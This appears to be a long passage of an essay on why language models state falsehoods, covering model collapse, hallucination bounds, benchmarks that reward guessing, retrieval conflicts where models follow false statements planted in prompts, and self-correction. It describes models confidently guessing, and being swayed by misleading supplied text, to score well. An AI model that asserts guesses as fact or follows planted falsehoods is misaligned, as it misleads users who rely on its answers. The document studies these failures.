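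A network can learn to do this if an expert is available during training. After the network acts, the expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals the right action. Training penalises the network for giving that action a low probability, whatever the network did. This method resembles DAgger but solves a different problem, self-delusion, which persists however good the network is and however much data it has. DAgger, by contrast, becomes less useful as a network gets better at predicting the expert.

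Recordings alone are generally not enough, because they don't include what the expert would have done after the network's own choices. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning this from recordings an open problem. They also expected the delusion to matter little when a system's observations reveal the hidden facts. For example, a model summarising a document that gives the date as 1989 has little reason to rely on its own guess about the date.

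Kulveit and colleagues likewise suggest that it could help a model to distinguish its own text from the user's, as an animal's brain distinguishes movements it caused from those it didn't. This distinction can keep the model from becoming certain of its guesses and give it a better estimate of how wrong they might be, but it can't confirm or correct them.

### Training on the output of earlier models

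When developers train a new model on text from older models, errors can pass from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models lose rare content first, and later ones may produce a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

Rare things disappear because a finite sample can miss them. If a word makes up one token in a thousand and a model produces 1,000 independent tokens, the probability that the word is missing is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A model that learns only from that sample won't learn to produce the word, so later generations trained the same way won't recover it.

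Averages drift as well. Suppose people's heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and each generation estimates the average from 100 heights that the previous one made up. Each generation adds a random error of about 1 centimetre, so after 100 generations the typical error is 10, the same as the walker's after 100 steps. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem about such chains, the models move ever further from the truth because the average drifts, not because variety is lost.

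Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, training each generation on text produced by the previous one. The model's predictions of real text got worse over the generations. When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data each time, the predictions got only slightly worse.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) shows that error grows much more slowly when developers keep old data than when they replace it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the squared error after n generations n times as large as after the first. If developers add new data to the old, the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the total, and their noise adds 1/i² times as much squared error as the first generation's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations,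 the squared error is 100 times its first-generation value if the data are replaced, but less than 1.64 times that value if they are kept.

Experiments with small language models fitted this well. The models got worse when artificial text replaced the original data, but not when it was added to that data. Generating more artificial text without keeping the original slowed the decline but didn't stop it. For a network that generated faces, adding generated images to the existing data greatly slowed the decline, but some details, such as glasses, still seemed to disappear.

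The "real" data in the language experiments were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So returning to a fixed body of text kept the models stable, even though people hadn't written it. The models were also like the walker on the bench, because their target never changed. Keeping a library from 2020 could stop later models from drifting away from its contents, but they would learn nothing from it about 2026.

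Recent work adds conditions to the reassurance. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier analyses implied, and that small fixed proportions aren't enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions. For diffusion models, which generate images and similar data, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports stable results when 90 per cent of each generation's data is fresh. The safe percentage depends on the type of model, how much data there is, and what counts as collapse.

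Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare material seriously, but they think the most dramatic predictions rely on developers deleting all their old data, which developers have no reason to do. OpenAI's models have kept improving at predicting unseen code, so there is no sign of a general collapse there, although an average score could hide the loss of rare material.

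Errors can be corrected between generations without more human text. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews methods in which a separate checker keeps only good outputs for the next round of training, or expert rules correct the outputs first. If a model writes 1,000 programs and a computer tests them all, keeping only the 300 that pass adds information that didn't come from the model. Such filtering helps only to the extent that the checker is accurate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work showing that biased selection can speed up collapse, which might happen if the checker were another model that makes the same mistakes.

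## Truthfulness in models that only predict text

Pretraining has no equivalent of the checker that keeps faulty programs out of the next round of training. A model gets the same reward for predicting a false sentence as for predicting a true one, so it is unclear why such a model would ever be truthful, or what would make it more truthful.

### Truthfulness and its neighbours

A truthful speaker asserts what is true and not what is false, but can also say "I don't know". Truthfulness therefore differs from accuracy, which is the share of questions answered correctly. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines the other 35. Another answers all 100 and gets 65 right. The second model is more accurate, but it asserts 35 falsehoods while the first asserts 5.

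*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A model that always declined would assert no falsehoods, but nobody would learn anything from it.

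Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Honesty means asserting only what one believes. Someone who reads out last year's timetable in good faith is honest, but what she says may be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It treats a model as having a belief if the model answers several related questions consistently, and counts a statement that contradicts that belief as a lie. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

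Grounding is different from truthfulness, because a grounded speaker can lie. When a tenant tells her landlord that a working oven is broken, her statement is false because it refers to that oven.

### Whether a text predictor has beliefs

If honesty requires beliefs, a system without them can be neither honest nor dishonest. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model has no beliefs in the full sense. He uses "bare model" to mean only the function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token, without a chatbot built around it.

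*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes how a model that only predicts text completes three prompts. It continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". To a reader, these are a fact about the world, a line from a rhyme and a fact about a novel, but in all three cases the model supplies a likely continuation.

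Shanahan argues that something counts as a belief about the world only if the believer can revise it in light of evidence from the world. A bare model has "no access to any external reality against which its words might be measured", so he concludes that it has no beliefs, though he accepts that it encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

He thinks it would be more natural to speak of beliefs if a chatbot regularly consulted a reliable website and updated itself to match, though the beliefs would belong to the whole system rather than to the language model alone. He says something similar about a system that made guesses about an image, checked them, and trained itself not to repeat the false ones. Most systems that handled images in 2022 did not work this way. Such a system might say "dog" only because there was a kennel in the picture.

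Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that his point is about when the word "belief" fits, and that he never meant that language models are "just" predictors in a deep metaphysical sense. The word was originally used for somebody who finds something out, for example by going to see whether a pot is full of water, and then acts or speaks differently. A simple chatbot can't go and look. The word fits better as engineers add vision, web access and the ability to run programs, and better still if they add a body.

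This account of belief is reasonable, but a chatbot already meets its requirements to a small degree. When a user mentions that a bridge has closed, the chatbot receives evidence from the world and can change its answer. Shanahan's view allows for this, since he treats how well the word "belief" fits as a matter of degree. The argument also does not show that a model without beliefs will say false things, since a printed tide table has no beliefs and can still be accurate.

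But in 2022 Shanahan also made the stronger claim that whatever mechanisms a bare model uses to predict text can't themselves be sensitive to whether the text is true. Researchers can test this by looking inside models.

### Tracking truth or tracking what people write

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) replies that a system whose only goal is to predict text can still track the truth as a means to that goal, just as a network might track the weather to predict the text of a town's newspaper.

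Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose the more specific reason that false statements tend to occur together, so noticing one helps to predict the next. Annotators had marked about 2 per cent of the events mentioned in a collection of news articles as certainly not having happened. Two such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance.

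To test whether this is enough to make a network track truth, they trained small transformers on pairs of statements, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with their nationality. In each pair, either both statements were correct or both were filled in at random. If half of the pairs are correct, a network that can distinguish the two kinds can reduce its surprise at the second statement by up to one bit. If 99 per cent are correct, the reduction is only about 0.08 bits. Even then, the networks learned the distinction. They first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones.

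This is good evidence against Shanahan's stronger claim, but "true" here means whatever claim about a subject appears most often in the training data. If most writers were wrong about a capital city, the same signal would mark the right answer as false.

Training a model to predict text also doesn't discourage it from following one falsehood with another, even when it recognises the first. In Ravfogel and colleagues' example, a text says that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that detects the falsehood can predict more confidently that the writer will go on to say that the Earth is flat. Tracking the truth improves the model's predictions in this case, but it does so by making the model more likely to produce another false statement.

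In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether prediction favours truth when true and false answers are equally common. He trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A network that copied these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to the possible incorrect ones together.

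When the errors were random, the largest network in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a 59 per cent share, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Smaller networks showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was 48.8 per cent, so even the largest network didn't prefer it. The networks did modestly favour the correct solution over a different false rule, so consistency doesn't always remove the preference for the correct solution. But in further tests on networks with up to 3 billion parameters, making the pattern of errors easier to learn lowered the correct solution's share from about 55 per cent to about 43 per cent.

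These networks were tiny by current standards and learned only from artificial problems, but the result suggests how both sides could be partly right. Models trained to predict text learn regularities in what people write. The truth is often one of these regularities, because people's mistakes tend to differ, but a popular misconception is one too.

### Why accurate text still leads to false statements

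Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the problem would remain even if everything in the training data were true. They compare writing a statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

In a hypothetical test, half of the statements are true ones from the source of the training text, and the other half are picked at random from a million plausible falsehoods. We count a language model as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above one in a million. Each falsehood makes up one two-millionth of the test, so if the model wrongly accepts a falsehood, it produces that falsehood at more than twice the rate at which it appears in the test.

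The model can also go wrong by rejecting true statements. Suppose it is calibrated in the weak sense that statements below the threshold make up the same share of its output as they do of the source text. If it rejects many true statements, it must often produce statements from below the threshold. There are far more false statements than true ones down there, so most of what it produces from that region will be false. Putting the two kinds of mistake together gives:

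rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgement − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

Where a model can't tell true statements from false ones, it will also produce false ones. Birthdays are the standard example, because nothing else about a person reveals which of the 365 possible dates (ignoring leap years) is correct.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses such one-off cases to estimate what a sample has missed. Here it implies that about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source would give birthdays that the training text never mentioned. The model can only guess these, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues' exact bound, which allows for chance in the sample,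 is about 18 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model. By contrast, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text mentions every capital many times.

A calibrated model can still state a guess as fact. If it has no information about a date, it can give each of the 365 possibilities a probability of about 1/365, which accurately reflects this. But the software then draws one date and prints it, and the reader sees a plain assertion. The model outputs "I don't know" only about as often as the people who wrote its training text did, which is rarely in texts such as obituaries, whose writers usually know the date.

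Models also make errors that missing data does not explain. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. It receives text as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters awkward. A related model that reasons before answering spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also invent references, even though most publications appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would.

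### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Developers select models by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

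They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining scores 0, a model gains on average by answering only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. At 60 per cent, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

A 2026 study tested a simple way of reducing errors on the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered a question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 per cent of the questions for Gemini 3 Pro, and from about 44 to 14 per cent for GPT-5. Correct answers also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 42 per cent for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method, even though it removed about two-thirds of the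 wrong answers. When the question stated how the answer would be scored, models that used the two answers scored better at every penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty was zero, they picked the better answer instead of declining.

The check used only information that the models already had, since a model that is guessing tends to guess differently the second time. Like majority voting, it can't supply a missing fact or catch a mistake that the model makes every time. But it shows that a system can become much more truthful without further correction from outside.

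### Whether false statements are inevitable

An earlier version of the birthday bound, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, applied only to calibrated models. Without an extra assumption, it also left open whether enough training text could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, remove that assumption and show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. The relevant quantity is "innovation", the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data.

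Suppose there are a million unseen statements, of which at most 1,000 are true, and the model can't distinguish them from the false ones. If unseen statements make up 10 per cent of its output, then on average at least 9.99 per cent of its output will be false. More training text may reduce how often the model produces unseen statements, but it won't make those statements any more likely to be true.

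The result depends heavily on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is about right for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to multiply can produce a correct product it has never seen. The networks trained on Othello also predicted legal moves in new games. Das and Srivastava's framework defines truth only by what the source of the text might say. They suggest that feedback on what statements mean could reduce hallucination while a model continues to innovate.

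Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every possible language model must hallucinate. They list all the models and all the questions, then define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

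But this proof defines a hallucination as any output other than the right answer, which includes "I don't know." It shows that no model can answer every question correctly, not that every model must assert something false. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that wouldn't hallucinate because it answers only from a calculator and a database of checked answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

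### Prediction without the senses

Predictive processing suggests a different explanation for why language models hallucinate. If perception is a hallucination that the senses keep under control, a language model hallucinates because it has no senses to do this. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (Barros, 2025) compares this with Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who are losing their sight see things that aren't there because the visual system fills in for the missing input.

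The comparison conflates two meanings of "hallucination". People with the syndrome usually realise that the images aren't real, so they can describe what they see without asserting anything false. Losing sensory control changes their experience, but they remain truthful because they know how far to trust it.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a person always perceives the world from a particular place and time, while training text comes from many places and times. A passage in which someone draws a sword and cries "Heretics must die!" could come from a history of the Middle Ages, a fantasy novel or a conversation between people playing a video game. A system that has to predict such fragments must allow for all these possibilities, and it will treat invented worlds as no less real than current affairs. They therefore suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly way, so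 that the model learns in a stable context.

These three diagnoses imply different patterns of error. If missing data and bad incentives cause the errors, errors should be most common where the training text has little information or follows no pattern, and rewarding models for declining to answer should reduce them. If the lack of sensory control is the cause, errors should occur wherever current input doesn't constrain the output, and changing the rewards shouldn't help much. If the lack of a vantage point is the cause, models should do worst on questions whose answers depend on where and when someone asks.

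A model can correctly give "Au" as the chemical symbol for gold every time with no new input, because the symbol appears very often in the training text and doesn't change. This counts against faulting a prediction just because it isn't checked against the world, though a defender of predictive processing could say that the errors corrected during training were enough for a fact like this.

The birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary doesn't change either, but a model is likely to guess it. The difference from the gold example comes from missing data, not a lack of senses, since the model had no senses in either case. Senses wouldn't help much anyway, because nobody can tell a stranger's birthday by looking at her. To avoid guessing, the model needs either the obituary or a habit of declining to answer when it doesn't know.

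Today's price of petrol better supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The training text may contain thousands of petrol prices, each correct when and where it was written down. The birthday bound doesn't apply, because it assumes that each question has one fixed answer. The model can't tell which of these prices, if any, applies to the person asking. It could truthfully quote an old price with its date, but if the price has since changed, it needs a new reading to give the right answer.

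Finally, suppose a user asks what is on her desk. Earlier text can't contain the answer. A model rewarded for guessing might mention a laptop and a mug, since many desks have them, and it might be right. A truthful model would reply that it can't see the desk, and it could learn to do this in training. But if she wants to know whether she left her keys there, someone will have to look or she will have to send a photograph.

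## Whether retrieval and tools supply the missing correction

A chatbot that can open a photograph can find out whether the keys are on the desk, and one with web access can look up today's petrol price. Many chatbots now have such tools, along with calculators and the ability to run programs. The tools bring new input into the prompt while the model is in use, but new input doesn't always correct anything. A tool result does the work of a prediction error only if four conditions hold:

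1. The model had an expectation about the result.
2. The result depends on the world and not only on the model.
3. The model, or the software around it, registers any mismatch between the two.
4. What the model says next changes to fit.

The first condition separates correcting someone from merely informing them. Someone who asks a stranger the time and believes the answer has learned something, but nobody has corrected her. So a tool result can be useful without meeting this condition. If one of the other conditions fails, a false statement may remain uncorrected after the lookup.

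*That's Deprecated! (2025)*, which studies conflicts between prompts and memory in code generation, offers a workable test for whether a language model has an expectation. It defines a model's "parametric knowledge", the knowledge stored in its weights, as the answer the model gives when the prompt contains only the question. By this test, a model can have an expectation even if it never stated one.

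Suppose a model gives a user an estimate of about 20 degrees for her living room, then queries a sensor, which returns 24. If the model then changes its answer to 24, the reading has met all four conditions. Usually, though, the model would query the sensor first and repeat the number. The reading would then correct no stated guess, but the user would get an equally good answer.

A compiler, which translates programs into a form computers can run, comes closest to providing a prediction error. When a model writes a call to a function, it is in effect predicting that the function exists, and if it doesn't, the compiler reports an error. That error depends partly on the program the model wrote, but also on the programming language and the installed software, which the model can't change by guessing. A successful compilation shows much less, because a program that adds sales tax twice will still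 compile. It will also pass the model's own tests if the model wrote them with the same misunderstanding.

An encyclopedia depends on the world through its writers, and only up to the time they wrote. The model probably also learned from an earlier version of the same encyclopedia. If the editors had a date wrong, there will be no mismatch between the article and the model's memory. Combining the visitor's expectation with the thermometer reading relied on the assumption that the two erred independently, but a model and its encyclopedia often share errors.

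The second condition can fail completely when another model wrote the search result. If a similar model guessed "1987" and someone published the guess, a search may return exactly what the searching model would have guessed. A page that a model wrote from this morning's traffic data is different, because its contents depend on the traffic.

### How retrieval works

Engineers often connect a language model to a collection of documents through retrieval-augmented generation. They divide the documents into short passages, and a network turns each passage into a vector. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors and adds them to the prompt. The language model then continues the extended prompt. With web search, the model usually writes the query itself, chooses which results to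 open, and may search again.

The standard procedure computes no prediction error on a retrieved passage, just as it computes none on a user's remark. In many systems, the passage also arrives before the model has given any answer. Retrieval of this kind adds evidence without testing a prediction.

Engineers can have the model answer before it retrieves a source, rather than after. If the model first writes that a museum closes at six and then opens the museum's website, it has a definite claim to compare with the source. This takes longer, and the model may still overlook a difference between the two.

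Adding evidence is often enough for short factual questions. In the study that had models answer SimpleQA questions twice, GPT-5 got 49 per cent right from memory when it answered every question. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. That is close to the maximum, since about 3 per cent of SimpleQA's items contain errors.

Another benchmark, from Google, tests memory and search separately. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 per cent on the memory test and 73.2 per cent on the search test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 and 83.8 per cent. The two tests use different questions, so the gaps don't measure exactly how much search helped.

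### When memory and text disagree

A model that finished training in early 2026 learned that Argentina's men were football's world champions. Spain beat them in that summer's final, so the model should accept a search result with the new champion. It should not accept a prompt containing the false statement that London is the capital of Poland. Predictive processing would treat this as a question of precision or, because the choice is between names rather than quantities, of each source's reliability.

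Suppose the model's memory gives Argentina a probability of 0.9 and Spain 0.1, and a page names Spain. If such pages are right 95 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives:

odds for Spain = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.1

That is a probability of about 68 per cent. If such pages were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would be about 14 per cent. A model that accounted for a tournament since its training might start by treating the two teams as equally probable, and the more reliable page would then raise Spain's probability to 95 per cent. So the model needs to account for the age of its training data as well as the reliability of the page.

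The model also needs a measure of how settled its memory is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge (2026)* describes one, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Facts that change or people dispute should produce more variation, because the training texts contradict one another about them.

Studies of whether models follow supplied text or their memorised answers have given very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped the names in passages, and models kept to their memorised answers 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues wrote fluent evidence for false answers, and models followed it 96 per cent of the time. When Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages at once, models answered from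 memory in fewer than 3.6 per cent of cases.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the memorised answer rather than the one in the prompt 30 per cent of the time for capitals, 58 per cent for official languages and 7 per cent for company founders. Some of the figures are low because the models hadn't memorised the answer in the first place. Many of the smaller models, for example, couldn't say who wrote the books in the test even without a false statement in the prompt.

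Several of the findings are consistent with models weighing sources by reliability. Larger models, which recall more facts, answered from memory more often. In 17 of the 31 models, memory was clearly stronger for countries that people mention often. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the prompt. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness (2026)* similarly found that models tested in more than one language were most vulnerable to misleading evidence when they could not recall the answer in either language.

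Other findings are hard to explain this way. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the wording of the question, for example by starting it with "Of course", one model's reliance on memory shifted by 95 percentage points. They also inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of this text, one model followed the false statement 93 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent. Other models followed it less often, by as much as 39 percentage points. A system that weighed its sources by reliability would have ignored the inserted text, because it contains no evidence about capitals.

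Precision therefore describes what a model should do here better than what these models did. Most of them were small by current standards, but a stronger model can have trouble too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. Not every such answer is a mistake, since a user who states a false premise may want the model to go along with it. But a model that accepts everything on a page will repeat the page's errors.

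### Finding a source and reading it

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, a benchmark that tests whether models with web search make claims that match their sources. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. In every domain except coding, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. To limit costs, they scored all 200 coding conversations but only 100 in each of the other three domains.

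An automated judge searched for each cited source, read the full text where it could, and checked whether the text supported the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if either the citation or the content failed. In coding, the judge instead looked for invented packages and functions, and a single one condemned the whole response. The percentages for two of the strongest models were:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
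|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, but Opus did slightly worse with it in coding, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law.

These hallucination rates can include true claims, because a claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to a paper that doesn't support it. A model without search also has to cite everything from memory. The judge makes mistakes too. In a check of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators about 88 per cent of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other about 93 per cent.

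Citing a real source was much easier than reporting it correctly. On the research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's faulty citations from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, but 29.5 per cent of its claims still lacked support in the source. For GPT-5.2, faulty citations fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. One claim cited the real SimpleQA paper but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when its creators had required answers that wouldn't change over time.

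Fan and colleagues suspect that titles are easier because they appear in many places online, whereas the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. Many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the search results. The lookup can then check that a paper exists but not its contents, so the model's description of them may still be a guess. A reader who clicks on the citation and finds a real paper could easily assume that the description is correct too.

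Mistakes also persisted within conversations, with between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappearing in later answers. In the domains with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on, perhaps because the models used their own earlier guesses as evidence. In coding the rates fell, probably because the questions became narrower.

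OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and The Next Web (2026) reported in September that its hallucination rate was 4.2 per cent, down from 12.2 per cent. That figure doesn't come from HalluHard, so it can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 30 per cent, but it does suggest that models have continued to improve.

### Correcting an answer after giving it

Checking an answer after writing it is closer to prediction error than reading a passage first, because the model has already committed to the answer. Early experiments had mixed results. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback could fail to improve them. A review by Kamoi and colleagues the same year also stressed that success depended on the feedback. Gou and colleagues' CRITIC system let a model use outside tools to criticise its answer before revising it.

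*Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection (2025)*, which summarises this work, adds that some methods relied on having the correct answers during self-correction. That is a large advantage. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. When it reviews all its answers, it spoils 10 per cent of the right ones and repairs 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It loses 8 and gains 6, so its score falls to 78. If something outside the model reliably identifies the 20 wrong answers, and the model revises only those, its score rises to 86. The model is no better at solving problems in the second case, but it now knows which answers to leave alone.

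Later models are better at noticing their own mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning (2025)* describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. All the models sometimes recovered, including ones whose developers had not advertised this ability. Only DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason at length before answering, avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. In one case, the output of a model without that training included a correction partway through, stating that the problem gave a discount of 30 per cent, not 50.

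*Can LLMs Correct Themselves? (2025)* found that extra rounds of self-correction could raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but did little for reasoning models, probably because they already do much of the checking as part of their first answer. The early finding that models can't reliably improve their own reasoning is therefore a poor guide to current models.

The discount was in the prompt, so the model could find the mistake by rereading. More reasoning helps less when the answer depends on a missing fact. On HalluHard's legal questions, increasing Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its hallucination rate only from 46.2 to 44.8 per cent. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 to 28.8 per cent when it went from no reasoning to a little, then rose at medium effort and fell to 25.7 per cent at high effort.

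Even perfect feedback helps only if the model acts on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this fourth condition by itself. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules a program could check, such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, including details such as how many words the model still had to cut. Each model had up to eight revisions.

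GPT-5.6 Sol eventually succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 per cent, while the weakest model managed 17.4 per cent. Worse first drafts don't explain the gap. Two small models revised the same drafts, all written by GLM-4 9B, to an exact length. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4 per cent of the time and GLM-4 9B itself 8.3 per cent. Another model typically left the word count unchanged whether the program's instruction was to cut 10 words or add 20. Failing models often resubmitted an earlier draft word for word.

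In the predictive theory, an error moves the estimate automatically, by an amount that depends on the error's precision. A language model receives a report of the error as more text, and must have learned how to use it. These tasks concerned word counts and wording, so they don't show how well the same models revise false beliefs. *Feedback Friction*, a 2025 study that Jiang and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing this. It found that models could persist with wrong answers even after receiving criticism from a source with access to the correct ones.

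### Fresh input and unchanged weights

For present facts, a good lookup restores the contact with the world that ended with training. A model that reads today's petrol price from the filling station's own page is getting a current reading, like the visitor who checks her thermometer again in the evening. Cojocariu objected that a language model's weights would stay the same if every fire went out tonight. With a live feed from the fire service, the weights would still stay the same, but the model's answers would change.

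Someone who shares Harnad's view could reply that lookup mostly adds more text by other people, and that a new edition of a Chinese dictionary is no more intelligible than the old one. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that a link to a store of information, which they call epistemic grounding, doesn't explain reference. But this objection concerns what gives words their meaning, not what makes an answer accurate. A sensor's reading of 24 depends on the temperature of the room whether it arrives as two digits or as a nerve signal, and that dependence makes the answer accurate.

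The unchanged weights matter more in practice. A model that finds out on Monday that a bridge has closed will start Tuesday's conversation with its old belief. Software can save a note and add it to later prompts, but the correction lasts only while the software keeps retrieving the note. Losing the correction matters little for petrol prices, because Monday's price would be out of date anyway. But a birthday doesn't change, so one lasting correction would fix a wrong one, whereas a model that relies on lookup can repeat the mistake in every conversation where it doesn't search.

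Whether a model searches depends largely on what it learned in training. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often about artworks and papers the researchers had invented than about obscure real ones. They suspect that obscure works leave enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. Guessing may also keep a model from searching. A model with high confidence that Argentina are still champions may answer at once, without retrieving a result that would contradict it. Developers can make the software search every time, which is slow and often unnecessary, or they can train the model on how its decisions to search turned out, which does change the weights.

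## Whether learning from the results of action supplies it

Training a model on how its searches turned out is a form of reinforcement learning. The model acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. This gives the model lasting feedback on its own actions, which Pezzulo and his colleagues thought passively trained systems lacked.

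### From an attempt to a change in the weights

Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times, and two of its programs pass a set of automatic tests. If developers give a reward of 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempts beat the average by 0.75, and the others fall short by 0.25. A common type of algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, roughly in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts had passed, or all had failed, the differences would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

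The differences are a kind of prediction error, but only about the reward, since they compare it with what the model usually gets. Developers usually exclude tool output from the calculation, so the algorithm doesn't directly train the model to predict what a compiler will report. A pass or a fail also carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, whereas 1,000 tokens of pretraining text with an average loss of 2 bits per token carry about 2,000 bits. That one bit is still useful because it concerns the model's own attempt, which may contain mistakes that no human writer ever made or corrected.

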